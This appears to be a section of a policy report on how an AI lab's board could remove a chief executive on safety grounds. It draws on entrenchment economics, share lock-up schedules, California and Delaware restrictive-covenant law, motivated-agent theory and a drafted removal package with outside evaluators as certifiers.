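A leader who lacks the votes to block her removal can still overturn it if other people would lose money when she goes. Altman held no shares in 2023 and most of his board had voted against him, but the staff letter and Microsoft's job offer brought him back. In the acceptance condition, such allies raise q, the leader's chance of winning. A lab can lower q by making staff, investors and suppliers depend less on one person.

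### How a leader becomes costly to replace

Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, explain how managers can make themselves hard to dismiss by spending the company's money on manager-specific investments, which are worth more under the current manager than under the best available replacement. Once the company has spent the money, the board compares only what the company would earn under each person.

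Suppose a lab's chief executive spends $2 billion on a data centre designed around her own research methods. The centre is worth $1.9 billion to the lab if she stays and $0.9 billion under a successor. The lab has lost $100 million on the project, and dismissing her would cost it another $1 billion. If she owns 1% of the lab, she loses $1 million on the bad investment, but she gains $10 million if she can turn even 1% of the $1 billion gap into higher pay.

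Personal promises can have the same effect. A researcher might turn down a rival's offer because the chief executive has promised her team more computing power next year. If the promise isn't in writing, a successor may not keep it. Shleifer and Vishny argue that managers prefer unwritten promises for this reason. Their example is Steven Spielberg, who threatened to stop making films with Warner if his friend Steve Ross, its chief executive, left.

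A lab's leader may have similar ties to the companies that supply its computing power. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus disclosed $417 billion in future computing and infrastructure leases. Some of Anthropic's suppliers also lend it money and buy its shares. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus treats Dario Amodei's reputation as a risk to the business. Suppliers and investors who trust Amodei personally would have a reason to oppose his removal, even if he arranged none of this to protect his job. A board can reduce dependence on the leader by having a second executive share every major relationship and by putting promises of money or computing power in writing.

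Investors may also dislike the removal power. During the OpenAI crisis, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. TIME reported that he told them it could not, partly because the directors the trust elects also owe duties to stockholders. A lab that wants a usable removal power has to persuade investors that the business would survive a removal.

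### What happens after a leader leaves

Shleifer and Vishny cite a 1985 study of sudden executive deaths, some of which led to large rises in the company's share price. Firing those executives might not have helped shareholders, though. Suppose an executive's personal ties are worth $3 billion to a company, while her pay and pet projects cost it $1 billion. If she dies, the company may inherit the ties and save the $1 billion. If the board fires her, she takes the ties with her and the company is $2 billion worse off.

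Too few AI labs have dismissed a founder to calculate the average loss to the lab. Amodei's departure from OpenAI in December 2020 offers some evidence, although he was its vice president for research and left by choice. Contrary Research reports that 14 other researchers eventually left to join Anthropic. OpenAI recovered well, and less than three years later investors were ready to value it at about $86 billion. But Anthropic's 13.4 billion shares were worth about $1.2 trillion at their closing price on 20 November 2026.

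A lab can therefore recover from losing a leader and still face a huge rival a few years later. This is a problem for a board that removes a leader on safety grounds, because she could then run a new lab where the board has no power over her.

A lab can replace large numbers of staff fairly quickly. Amodei said in November 2024 that Anthropic had grown from about 300 people to 950 in less than a year. The few researchers who know how to run the largest training jobs would probably take much longer to replace, so they are the people a lab most needs to keep after its leader is removed.

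### Giving staff less to lose

Employees have less reason to defend a leader if dismissing her can't stop them from selling their shares. In 2023, OpenAI's staff were waiting for one big sale to buyers who could still withdraw. At a listed lab, staff can sell to anyone, and the company can set the dates on which they can sell in advance. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) sets out when holders can sell Anthropic's locked-up shares.

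| Date | Shares released (up to) | Value at $88.30 a share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 November 2026, first day of trading | 315 million | $28 billion |
| 15 December | 303 million | $27 billion |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | $27 billion |
| 19 January | 353 million | $31 billion |
| 2 February | 353 million | $31 billion |
| Second full trading day after the annual results | 1.7 billion | $150 billion |

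The first release covered shares held by current and former staff and other insiders, but not the founders. Later releases include investors' shares, and more follow over the next year, so most holders are not waiting for a single release date.

Fixed resale dates do not protect shareholders from a fall in the share price, though. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that the first release could not exceed 10% of the group's locked-up securities. If 315 million shares were the full 10%, the group still had about 2.8 billion locked up, worth roughly $250 billion. A 10% fall in the share price after a dismissal would reduce the value of those shares by about $25 billion.

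Anthropic has also considered requiring staff to sell shares through preset plans, according to *Anthropic may mandate employee stock sale plans post IPO*. These plans set the timing, amount and price of sales in advance, so staff could keep selling when they knew something that investors did not, such as what an unreleased model can do. But if a plan set a minimum price, sales would stop as soon as a leader's dismissal pushed the share price below it.

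A lab can also pay people to stay. If it promised 200 key researchers $25 million each in cash for still being there a year after the chief executive leaves, the total would be $5 billion, less than 4% of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says Anthropic had on hand before it listed. Cash is better than shares because a researcher who expects her colleagues to leave will also expect the shares to fall.

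A rich rival could match the offer. Microsoft was preparing to spend about $25 billion on OpenAI's staff, and matching a $5 billion retention plan would have raised that cost by only a fifth. The plan would also give 200 influential people a financial reason to want their leader removed. The lab could avoid this by paying them on a fixed date regardless of who was in charge, but it would then spend the $5 billion even if it never removed anyone.

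The lab should make the payment at the end of the year. Vaquill, a legal information site, reports that California now bans new contracts from including "stay-or-pay" terms, which make workers repay money if they leave too soon.

### A successor and a waiting period

A leader who makes herself hard to replace is safer from removal because the next best person would be much less able to do the job. A lab can narrow that gap by preparing a successor. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, it had Mira Murati ready as interim chief executive, but she joined the revolt against the board three days later. Directors should choose the deputy themselves, ask early whether that person would serve after a contested dismissal, and let the deputy deal directly with the main suppliers.

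The leader can undermine a succession plan by promoting someone loyal or driving out someone independent. A named successor also gains from the leader's dismissal, so the board should check any evidence she gives against the leader especially carefully. Murati, for example, supplied much of the evidence against Altman, although there is no sign that she did so to get his job.

The successor's pay is also hard to design. *Managerial Legacies and Entrenchment* points out that a new manager's results partly reflect her predecessor's decisions, which makes it harder to reward her for her own work. If a lab's new leader withdraws a dangerous model and revenue falls, a revenue-based bonus would punish her for doing what the board wanted. For the first year or two, the lab could instead reward her for keeping key researchers and completing overdue safety tests.

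A notice period on full pay, often called garden leave, keeps departing employees on the payroll but away from the office and rivals. A month's notice would have lasted longer than the whole OpenAI dispute. For 770 people earning $300,000 a year, it would have cost about $19 million in salary, a small fraction of what their shares were worth. It would also give the board time to explain its decision to people who were still employees. But a lab can't operate with its entire staff on garden leave, so notice periods are useful only if a minority resigns.

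### Promises not to recruit

The two largest independent labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, are Delaware corporations based in San Francisco. Delaware and California treat promises to a former employer very differently.

Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids contracts to the extent that they restrain anyone from a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions (Greenberg Traurig's *California Appellate Court’s Expansive Opinion Creates Doubt Over Employee Nonsolicitation Agreements* (2018) quotes the wording). In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's Supreme Court held that the section voids agreements not to compete. So a lab generally can't stop a researcher in California from joining a rival, and a court might object to a long period of garden leave for the same reason.

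*Edwards* did not settle whether a company can stop people from recruiting their former colleagues, according to Covington's *Rulings Question the Enforceability of Employee Non-Solicitation Covenants in California* (2019). In *Loral v. Moyes* (1985), a California appeal court had upheld a former executive's promise not to raid his old company's staff. The executive had offered jobs to two key employees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

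Another appeal court was much less sympathetic in a dispute over travel-nurse recruiters who had moved to a competitor, summarised in Justia's *AMN Healthcare, Inc. v. Aya Healthcare Services, Inc* (2018). Their old employer had banned former employees from recruiting its staff. The courts barred it from enforcing that ban against any former Californian employee and made it pay the other side's legal fees.

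Lawyers disagreed about how far the AMN ruling went. Seyfarth stressed that recruiting was these employees' profession, which would leave room to ban a chief executive from soliciting colleagues. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Court Limits Use of Employee Non-Solicitation Agreements* (2018) noted that the court doubted whether any such ban could survive, however narrow. Crowell & Moring's *A Nail in the Coffin* reports that at least two federal judges in California then refused to enforce similar terms. A lab could still argue that *Loral* covers a leader who tries to take hundreds of colleagues with her, but its removal package should not depend on winning that argument.

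Delaware courts are much more willing to enforce contracts that let people compete but make them give up money if they do. The main case is the Delaware Supreme Court's *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge* (2024), about share awards to a former employee of a car-parts company. The court held that judges should enforce such terms as ordinary contracts, without asking whether they are reasonable, because the employee remains free to work for a rival. This applies even to money the employee has already received, as the law firm Debevoise (2024) explains.

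Richards Layton's *An Overview of Recent Delaware Case* (2025) describes Delaware judges as reluctant to narrow an excessive ban to make it lawful. A lab is therefore in a stronger legal position if it makes a payment conditional than if it bans the conduct outright.

But the Delaware rule may not apply to a leader the board has dismissed. Mayer Brown (2025) says that courts skip the reasonableness test if the employee leaves voluntarily, and it is unclear whether resigning at the board's request would count. The rule also concerns competing, so it may not cover a dismissed leader who organises a mass departure without joining a competitor herself. According to Brennecke, a Delaware lawyer, the court also left some room to refuse to enforce extreme clawbacks. A California court might apply California law to someone who works in the state.

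A lab can reduce these risks by offering a departing leader new money if she agrees not to recruit for a few months, rather than threatening to take away her vested shares. But the offer still fails if a rival promises to replace whatever she gives up. Anthropic's employee voting stock, which holders lose if they join a competitor, is an even weaker deterrent because it carries no claim on profits.

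### Investors' and lenders' contracts

A key-person clause lets an investor or lender withhold money or demand it back if a named executive leaves. Shleifer and Vishny cite debt that falls due when management changes as an example of a contract that openly entrenches managers. A lab that wants to be able to remove its leader should refuse such clauses and offer conditions based on results instead.

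Some of Anthropic's financing works this way. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. The chip company Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, in place of rent for its equipment. The notes carry 9% interest if issued in normal conditions and 13% if issued during a "Breach Period". On the full $42 billion, the difference would be about $1.7 billion a year.

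Funding conditions based on results can still protect a leader if her exit would drive away customers or delay a model. A lab could ask for a six-month grace period after a change of chief executive, during which missed targets would not count. Funders would probably charge for that. They could also decline to invest again, which no contract term prevents, so a lab with plenty of cash is in a much better position to remove its leader than one that needs money soon.

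Rijo also reports that two charities gave Amodei irrevocable proxies, which let him vote their shares. If such a proxy belongs to the person rather than the office, a dismissed leader could keep voting the shares. A lab can avoid this by having the proxy written so that it passes to the leader's successor.

### When the staff may be right

Employees can often tell better than outside directors when a board is wrong about its leader, because they see the test results and know how the leader behaves in meetings. OpenAI's directors relied on accounts that Sutskever had not checked, and an outcry from staff might reasonably have made them look again at the evidence.

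Employees can also press a lab to be more careful. In May 2024 Jan Leike, one of OpenAI's safety leaders, resigned, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and soon joined Anthropic. Terms that make it hard for hundreds of employees to follow a popular leader to a rival also make it hard for safety researchers to leave a careless lab. This is a good reason to prefer fixed share-sale dates and retention pay to such terms.

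A staff letter like the one at OpenAI is poor evidence about whether a leader is safe, because money and peer pressure may explain many of the signatures. The staff who signed it called for new directors, but they demanded Altman's return without asking those directors to review his dismissal first.

A charter could give employees a more reliable way to object. Staff would vote by secret ballot 30 days after a leader's dismissal, and if a majority opposed it, an outside body would have to review the board's evidence and confirm or reverse the decision. The reviewers would learn from the ballot how strongly staff objected, but staff could not reinstate the leader themselves. The delay would let tempers cool and give the board time to show employees whatever evidence it could share. If the board had made a mistake, though, the lab would spend at least a month under the wrong leader, and some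 of its best researchers might leave before the decision was reversed.

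## Leaders who care more about mission or power than money

Sam Altman had no OpenAI shares to lose when he was fired in 2023, and he still fought to get his job back. Severance and vesting terms work only on leaders who care enough about money to change their behaviour for it. Some lab leaders say they don't, and some of their behaviour supports this claim.

### Three reasons to stay

A leader who mainly wants wealth will leave if leaving pays better. One who mainly wants to be in charge would lose her power, which is one of the private benefits in the acceptance condition and is hard to replace with money. A large enough payment could still outweigh that loss, but if she is already rich, it may have to be larger than any board could defend.

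A third kind of leader believes that if she leaves, someone less careful will win the race to build the most powerful AI. She may then feel a duty to resist the board. Paying her to leave doesn't address this worry, because it doesn't make the rival more careful, and she may see the payment as a bribe.

Lab leaders have worried about concentrated control of AI since the labs' early years. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk that OpenAI's goal included avoiding an "AGI dictatorship", meaning one person's control of AI as capable as people, and objected to a structure that could give Musk that control. In August 2026 Altman told a podcaster that he feared a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). Such statements don't predict how a leader would react to being dismissed,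 because the same fear could lead a leader either to welcome a board's oversight or to keep control away from everyone else.

The acceptance condition can include this belief. Suppose the leader in the earlier worked example would give up $10 billion to turn certain disaster with AI into certain success. Each percentage-point increase in the chance of success is then worth $100 million to her. She has even odds of winning a fight, and without this belief she would leave for $330 million.

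| What she believes | Smallest payment she accepts ($ million) |
| --- | --- |
| Her staying makes no difference to the chance of success | 330 |
| Her staying adds 1 point | 380 |
| Her staying adds 5 points | 580 |
| Her staying adds 20 points | 1,330 |
| Her staying adds 5 points, but a public fight costs 2 points whoever wins | 380 |
| Her successor would do better by 2 points | 230 |

If the lab can persuade her that a successor would be almost as good, so that she thinks her staying adds one point rather than five, it saves $200 million. If she is certain that her departure means catastrophe, no payment will be enough to make her leave.

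A sincere belief in the mission can also make a leader easier to remove. Someone who wants AI to be safe should take a credible warning that her own conduct is dangerous seriously, and the warning might move her from the third row of the table to the last. But if she distrusts the directors, she will fight harder because she believes in the mission. With a leader like this, carefully checked evidence would probably help a board more than a larger severance budget.

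### What lab leaders say about money, and what they do

*Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) reports on an interview Altman gave to Vanity Fair. Altman confirmed that he holds no direct equity in OpenAI, only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old Y Combinator investment. He said he used to be very motivated by money but that there is no more "stuff" he wants. Asked whether he does the job for power, he said this "would be closer to true". He also said he wanted the most interesting and impactful job in the world, and to leave a mark.

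People describe their own motives selectively, so Sam Altman's choice in 2023 to return to OpenAI rather than run a new lab at Microsoft is better evidence of his motives than what he says about them. But that choice doesn't show whether he cared more about power or the mission, since either would have made him want to return.

Altman now regrets turning down equity, a decision he called "this big trust-destroying thing". A large grant would give OpenAI's board something to withhold from him. But he says he has little left to buy, and the shares would give him a personal reason to favour growth. Granting them mainly so that the board could threaten to take them away would do more harm than good.

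Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. Dario Amodei set out the pledge in a January 2026 essay, where he warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). At the offering price, the pledges were worth $112 billion, or about $16 billion per founder. But Anthropic's prospectus describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients.

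If Amodei applied the pledge to a removal payment of $250 million in shares, he would keep only $50 million. The other $200 million would go to charity, on top of the about $16 billion he already plans to give, so it would matter to him only as much as he values that extra giving.

The founders' voting arrangements are better evidence of their motives than the pledge, because the arrangements are binding. They could give away nearly all their wealth and still control the general vote, the opposite of what people mainly interested in money would want. This fits a love of power and a belief in the mission equally well. Some separate evidence of belief in the mission is Anthropic's statement in its filing that it has passed up "commercially attractive offerings", such as image and video generation, to save computing power for research and safety. That choice probably cost it revenue, although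 concentrating on fewer products can also be good business.

The founders still have reason to care about the share price despite their pledges. A 10% fall would reduce their planned giving by about $11 billion. It would also take about $7 billion from Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which held shares worth about $74 billion on 23 November. A founder could therefore sincerely argue that dismissing him would cost charities billions of dollars.

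One rule in the founders' joint company may discourage a leader from resigning when asked. A founder can lose his place in the company for quitting, for selling too many shares or for being removed for "cause", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a repost of a Reuters report. The report does not list dismissal without cause. If Amodei resigned at the board's request, he might lose his say over 50.1% of the general vote, but he might keep it if he refused and the board dismissed him without cause. The founders could fix this by suspending a leader's say for the same fixed period after either kind of exit.

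### Why believers need less pay

Economists use the term "motivated agents" for people who value an organisation's purpose for its own sake. Besley and Ghatak modelled how employers should pay them in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005). In their model, an employer can't observe effort, so it pays a bonus if a project succeeds. Workers try harder when success is worth more to them, whether the reward is money or satisfaction.

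Suppose success is worth $60 million to a lab, and each $1 million that a manager gains from success raises the chance of success by one percentage point. If the manager cares only about money, the lab does best by offering a $30 million bonus for success, and the project succeeds 30% of the time. If she also values success itself at $20 million, the best bonus falls to $20 million and the chance of success rises to 40%.

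The model fits studies that Besley and Ghatak cite, in which nonprofit hospitals relied less on performance bonuses for managers than for-profit hospitals did. But as competition increased, the nonprofits tied top managers' pay more closely to financial results. AI labs that compete with ordinary companies for executives may do the same.

The theory is about how hard people work if they stay, so it does not show how a leader would respond to dismissal. It is more useful for predicting the response of her staff. If the new leadership changes the mission and the manager in the example stops caring about the project, its chance of success falls from 40% to 20% at the old bonus. Raising the bonus to $30 million brings it back only to 30%. Besley and Ghatak expect the damage to fade as the organisation recruits people who share its new purpose, but a lab in a close race might not have time for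 that.

### When pay spoils a good deed

Paying people to do something good can sometimes make them less willing to do it. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, review the main experiments. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that schoolchildren collecting for charity raised about a third less money when they earned a 1% commission, while a 10% commission restored most of the loss. They also found that when day-care centres fined parents for arriving late, more parents came late, even after the centres dropped the fine. In experiments on employment contracts, people put in less effort when the contract threatened fines for poor work.

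Bénabou and Tirole explain such results by people's concern for their reputation, including how they see themselves. A reward for a good deed adds money but makes everyone, including the person who did it, less sure of her motives, which can reduce the respect and satisfaction she gets from it. Suppose a leader who steps down unpaid gains a reputation for putting safety first that is worth $80 million to her. If a $50 million payment cuts the value of that reputation to $20 million, she is $10 million worse off than if she had stepped down unpaid. A payment of $200 million would still persuade her, even if it destroyed the reputation completely.

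The model also predicts that people may hesitate to refuse a reward, because observers can suspect them of doing good only to look good. Altman's regret about turning down equity fits this prediction rather well.

None of these experiments involved hundreds of millions of dollars or a chief executive, and Bénabou and Tirole stress that plenty of evidence shows incentives work in ordinary jobs. The results are a good reason to avoid a small, well-publicised payment for leaving, but a much weaker reason to stop a leader from keeping her shares under a contract she signed years earlier.

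An unusual clause can also reveal what the directors think. In *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, Benabou and Tirole (2003) used a model to show that an incentive can discourage people if it suggests that their boss has a low opinion of the task or of their ability. Similarly, a leader who is the only one given a safety-removal clause might conclude that the board expects to use it. The board could avoid this by giving every senior executive the same clause when they join.

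### Founders who chose control

Many founders outside AI have had to choose between money and control, which Wasserman (2008), in *The founder's dilemma*, calls being "rich" and being "king". Founders who give up more equity to attract investors and colleagues tend to build more valuable companies, but those companies often replace them.

Noam Wasserman's later study, *The throne vs. the kingdom*, covered 6,130 American start-ups and found that those whose founder still controlled the board or held the top job were significantly less valuable. In *Founder's Dilemmas*, a talk about his research, Wasserman said that founders who kept full control owned stakes worth 52% as much as those of founders who had given up the most control.

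If founders knew that they were giving up $48 million by keeping control, control must have been worth at least that much to them. They probably gave up less, because investors compete to fund the most promising companies and can demand control in return. Some founders may have kept control because no investor offered them a deal that would have made them rich.

Few founders who lose the top job give it up willingly. *Do You Want To Be Rich* (2016) reports that almost half of founding chief executives are out of the job within four years, and that 75% of those were fired. *The transition from founder to CEO* (van Dijk, 2018), a summary of Wasserman's work, reports that most are shocked when investors insist they step down. Jack Dorsey, Twitter's first chief executive, compared being asked to step down to "being punched in the stomach".

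These founders lost their jobs anyway because other people had the power to remove them. Musk and Anthropic's founders may be no more attached to control than the average founder, but they have far more votes to help them keep it.

### Paying rulers to leave

The closest evidence on whether leaders will trade power for money or safety comes from political leaders, because other governments have sometimes offered them one or the other to leave. Yahya Jammeh, who had ruled The Gambia for 22 years, lost an election in December 2016, conceded and then changed his mind. After weeks of failed talks, neighbouring states sent in troops in January 2017 while mediators kept offering him a safe way out, and he left for Equatorial Guinea within days. In terms of the acceptance condition, the troops lowered his chance of winning and exile improved what he could expect after leaving. He left only after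 the troops entered, which suggests that the offer alone was not enough.

A promise of safety also has to be believable. Charles Taylor gave up the presidency of Liberia in 2003 and went into exile in Nigeria, which handed him over for trial three years later. An international court sentenced him to 50 years in prison. Rulers who later faced similar charges had good reason to doubt an offer of exile.

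A lab's board can promise to pay a former leader's legal costs, but it can't stop a prosecutor from charging her. Like severance, the promise should apply only to dangers that she disclosed.

The Mo Ibrahim Prize is a more direct test of money. It offers $5 million over ten years to elected African leaders who govern well and leave office when their constitutional term ends. The foundation behind it has found no suitable winner in most years since the first award in 2007. That record is discouraging but not conclusive, because nobody knows how many rulers the prize influenced or whether the winners would have left on time without it. For a corrupt ruler, $5 million is tiny compared with what staying in office is worth, and a removal payment would be similarly small for a founder with $20 billion.

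Rulers often fear prison or death after leaving office, whereas a dismissed lab leader can expect a comfortable life and another job. A guarantee of personal safety is therefore worth less to her, and more of any offer to get her to leave would have to compensate for the power she gives up.

### A smaller role, or money for a cause

A lab could let a removed leader stay on in a safety research role, so that she keeps some influence over the mission and the lab still has her knowledge. Knowledge at Wharton's *What happens to a business when the founder leaves* describes research by Danny Kim suggesting that investors may do better not to push founders out, because founders have the authority and vision to make changes from within.

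That authority is also dangerous, because staff may keep taking their questions to her and she would be well placed to organise a return. After Augusto Pinochet gave up Chile's presidency in 1990, he remained head of the army for eight years, and the army twice staged shows of force while investigators were looking into his family's finances. A former leader should therefore have no control over staff, budgets or releases, and her role should end on a fixed date unless her successor renews it. The role suits a leader who took risks openly, but one who hid test results should have no part in safety work.

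The lab could instead give money to a cause the leader chooses. This would harm her reputation less than severance, since she would not profit personally. A hired chief executive with modest savings might care a great deal about being able to direct $100 million to AI safety research.

A gift of $250 million would matter much less to Amodei, because it would add under 2% to what he already plans to give away. Besley and Ghatak also note that giving money to an organisation may be a poor substitute for working in it, because people value their own part in the work. The lab would have to bar the money from funding a rival lab or a campaign to reinstate the leader. A devoted leader might also provoke her own removal if that were enough to claim the gift.

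### A public statement and a neutral hearing

Allowing a leader to publish her side of the story has almost no downside, and it gives her a way to act on her sense of duty. If she thinks the board is making a terrible mistake, she can warn regulators and the public without having to keep control of the company. The board could publish its reasons at the same time, so that staff hear both sides. Lawyers could remove security details from both statements, but neither side should be able to edit the other's argument.

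A persuasive statement could also start the revolt the board wants to avoid. Altman's supporters needed only a weekend to organise, and at a listed lab investors could react within minutes. This risk is worth taking if the board's evidence is good. If the directors' case would collapse as soon as the leader replied, they should probably not dismiss her yet.

A hearing before a neutral panel would give the leader a way to return to her job that doesn't depend on pressure. In the worked example, leaving out any belief she has about the mission, a public fight with even odds is worth $430 million to her. A hearing with the same odds is worth $450 million because she avoids the cost of the fight, so she would choose it without any payment. If she thought she had only a 20% chance with the panel, she would want $190 million to choose the hearing.

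The drawback of making the hearing attractive to the leader is that the leader may win it. A panel of lawyers might also misjudge technical evidence, while a panel of AI researchers would probably include people with friends or investments at one of the labs. The lab should appoint the members before any dispute, set a deadline of perhaps 60 days, and put someone else in charge of the lab until the panel decides.

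The chip company Nvidia had no such panel when it reinstated Jensen Huang in November 2026, days after its chair had ruled that out. The directors said that meetings with him had satisfied them of his "candor and ability" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia’s Board Reinstates Jensen Huang As CEO In Surprise Move*), and that government input had made them confident he posed no national security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*). They may have been right, but outsiders have no good way to tell whether the directors had learned something new or given in to pressure. That would be easier to judge with a panel that published its reasons and that the board had not chosen for the occasion.

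### A successor with the same mission

A leader who worries about what will happen without her will worry less if she trusts her successor. Besley and Ghatak suggest that promoting insiders can help preserve an organisation's mission, which would also reassure the staff. A leader who rejects every plausible successor, including people she once called excellent, may care more about being in charge than about the mission.

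A general promise to keep the mission won't reassure her much. Anthropic's charter commits the company to "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", and both a reckless leader and a careful one could claim to do that. Specific commitments would be more convincing. The board could promise, for example, to spend at least a tenth of the lab's computing power on safety research for three years, or to keep an existing limit on which models it releases.

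The leader should be able to comment on candidates to succeed her but not veto them, because she could use a veto to block her replacement or install someone who would take her instructions. Even an insider who acts in good faith may share the habits that worried the board.

The hardest case is a leader who fears a particular rival lab. She will want her successor to keep pace with it, but the board may be removing her because her lab is moving too fast. An agreement between the two labs to slow down together would ease her fear better than anything in her contract, but her board can't make the rival sign one.

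## A removal package drafted and tested

A lab can't know which kind of leader it might need to remove: a hired chief executive, a very rich founder or someone who controls the votes. It therefore needs several terms that work together. The package below is hypothetical and its sums are illustrative, but it draws on the evidence about severance, golden parachutes, vesting and control.

### Pay that already depends on safety

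Some companies already tie executives' pay to goals similar to safety. In 2024, after hackers had used its systems to read US officials' emails, Microsoft made a third of the individual part of its senior leaders' bonuses depend on cybersecurity. Its CEO, Satya Nadella, also asked the board to reduce his own cash bonus. He received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million, though his total pay that year was still about $79 million.

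Lucian Bebchuk and Holger Spamann proposed in 2010 tying bank executives' pay to the value of the bank's bonds as well as its shares, so that executives would bear some of the losses they caused lenders. This would work less well at an AI lab, because most of the people the lab could harm hold neither its bonds nor its shares.

Both ideas affect how a leader behaves in the job, not whether she accepts losing it. The labs' recent promises to the US government are mostly about inspection. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments described in *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five deadlines for the signatories, none of which concerns a leader's pay or tenure.

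### The clauses

Suppose a trust elects four of a lab's seven directors. The chief executive has $250 million of unvested shares, which vest at about $8 million a month, and special shares that carry 20% of the votes. Being in charge is worth $300 million to her. With the other inputs from the earlier examples, the smallest payment she would accept for leaving quietly, in millions of dollars, is

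4.5 × her percentage chance of winning a fight − 20

At even odds that is $205 million, as before.

The package starts with a definition:

> A safety-motivated removal is a dismissal without cause, or a resignation at the board's written request, where the board recorded before the vote that it was acting mainly because specific conduct by the chief executive had made the company's AI materially more dangerous to people outside the company.

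"Specific conduct" rules out a general loss of confidence, and "people outside the company" rules out a product that merely embarrasses the lab. The definition covers risks that the leader took openly. If she instead hid test results from the board or released a model that the safety committee had halted, the board can dismiss her for cause, and her unvested shares stay frozen until an arbitrator decides whether the board was right. The board can also suspend her on full pay for 30 days while outside lawyers investigate.

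**Payment.** After any dismissal without cause, the lab pays her the cash value of the shares that would have vested over the next 12 months, $100 million. After a certified safety removal, it pays her 18 months' worth, $150 million. The rest of her unvested shares lapse. The lab values the shares at their average price over the month before the removal and pays in monthly instalments from money it set aside when she signed.

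The safety payment is larger because a leader removed on safety grounds is more likely to fight. A chief executive with poor results has few defenders, and $100 million is enough to keep her from fighting if she thinks her chance of winning is below about 27%. A leader who is making staff and investors rich has a better chance, and $150 million is enough if she thinks it is below about 38%. She also gets the extra $50 million if the board dismisses her for delaying a model over safety, because otherwise it would cost the lab less to dismiss a cautious leader than a reckless one.

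**Fighting.** She loses the remaining instalments if, within six months, she recruits colleagues for a rival, organises investors or suppliers against the decision, or withholds records that her successor needs. She can appeal, publish her side and warn anyone about a danger without losing any money. The lab withholds money rather than banning her from recruiting because California courts often refuse to enforce such bans.

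**Votes.** When the board dismisses her, her special votes stop counting and she gives up her board seat. If the certifier confirms the safety grounds, her votes stay suspended for two years. If not, she gets them back immediately.

On the day of the dismissal, the board tells staff and the public what kind of conduct it objected to, who is in charge and when the certifier will rule. It also confirms that the dates when staff can sell shares have not changed. The dismissed leader's own statement goes out at the same time. A month later, staff vote by secret ballot, and a majority against the dismissal triggers an outside review.

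**Appeal.** An arbitrator whom neither side chose has 60 days to decide whether the vote was valid and whether the board's factual claims were true. If the vote was invalid, the leader gets her job back. If the claims were false, the board must vote again, and if it still wants her gone, the lab pays her the full $250 million. A false accusation could therefore cost the lab an extra $100 million. If the arbitrator could also overrule the board's judgement of the risk, the leader would have more reason to appeal instead of fighting in public, but the arbitrator would then be deciding who runs the lab.

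### Who decides that safety was the reason

The board can dismiss the leader without waiting for a certificate, because a slow certifier could otherwise block an urgent removal. The certificate affects only the extra $50 million and the two-year suspension of her votes.

The directors know the evidence and can act within hours, but they should not certify their own reasons. Otherwise, a board could silence a shareholder with 20% of the votes just by writing a paragraph about safety.

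Some outside evaluators already work inside the labs. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had started work there with "employee-like access". A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four outside groups. Two of them published their terms, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects further details. The White House accord adds outside auditors.

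| Outsider | Access | Right to publish | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk staff | Anthropic can't block reports but can require redactions in preset categories; METR can say publicly whether it thinks they are justified | Anthropic |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Mowshowitz |
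| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected alignment tests | Results on released models only, with possible redactions | Transluce |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results | Its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | OpenAI |
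| Auditors under the accord | Depends on contracts that the companies have until 31 December to sign | No deadline requires publication | Stan |

The fourth group, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that the lab might buy would be a poor judge of the lab's chief executive.

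METR has the best claim to be a certifier because it has already publicly contradicted a company that hosted it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It held about fifteen interviews and took no payment.

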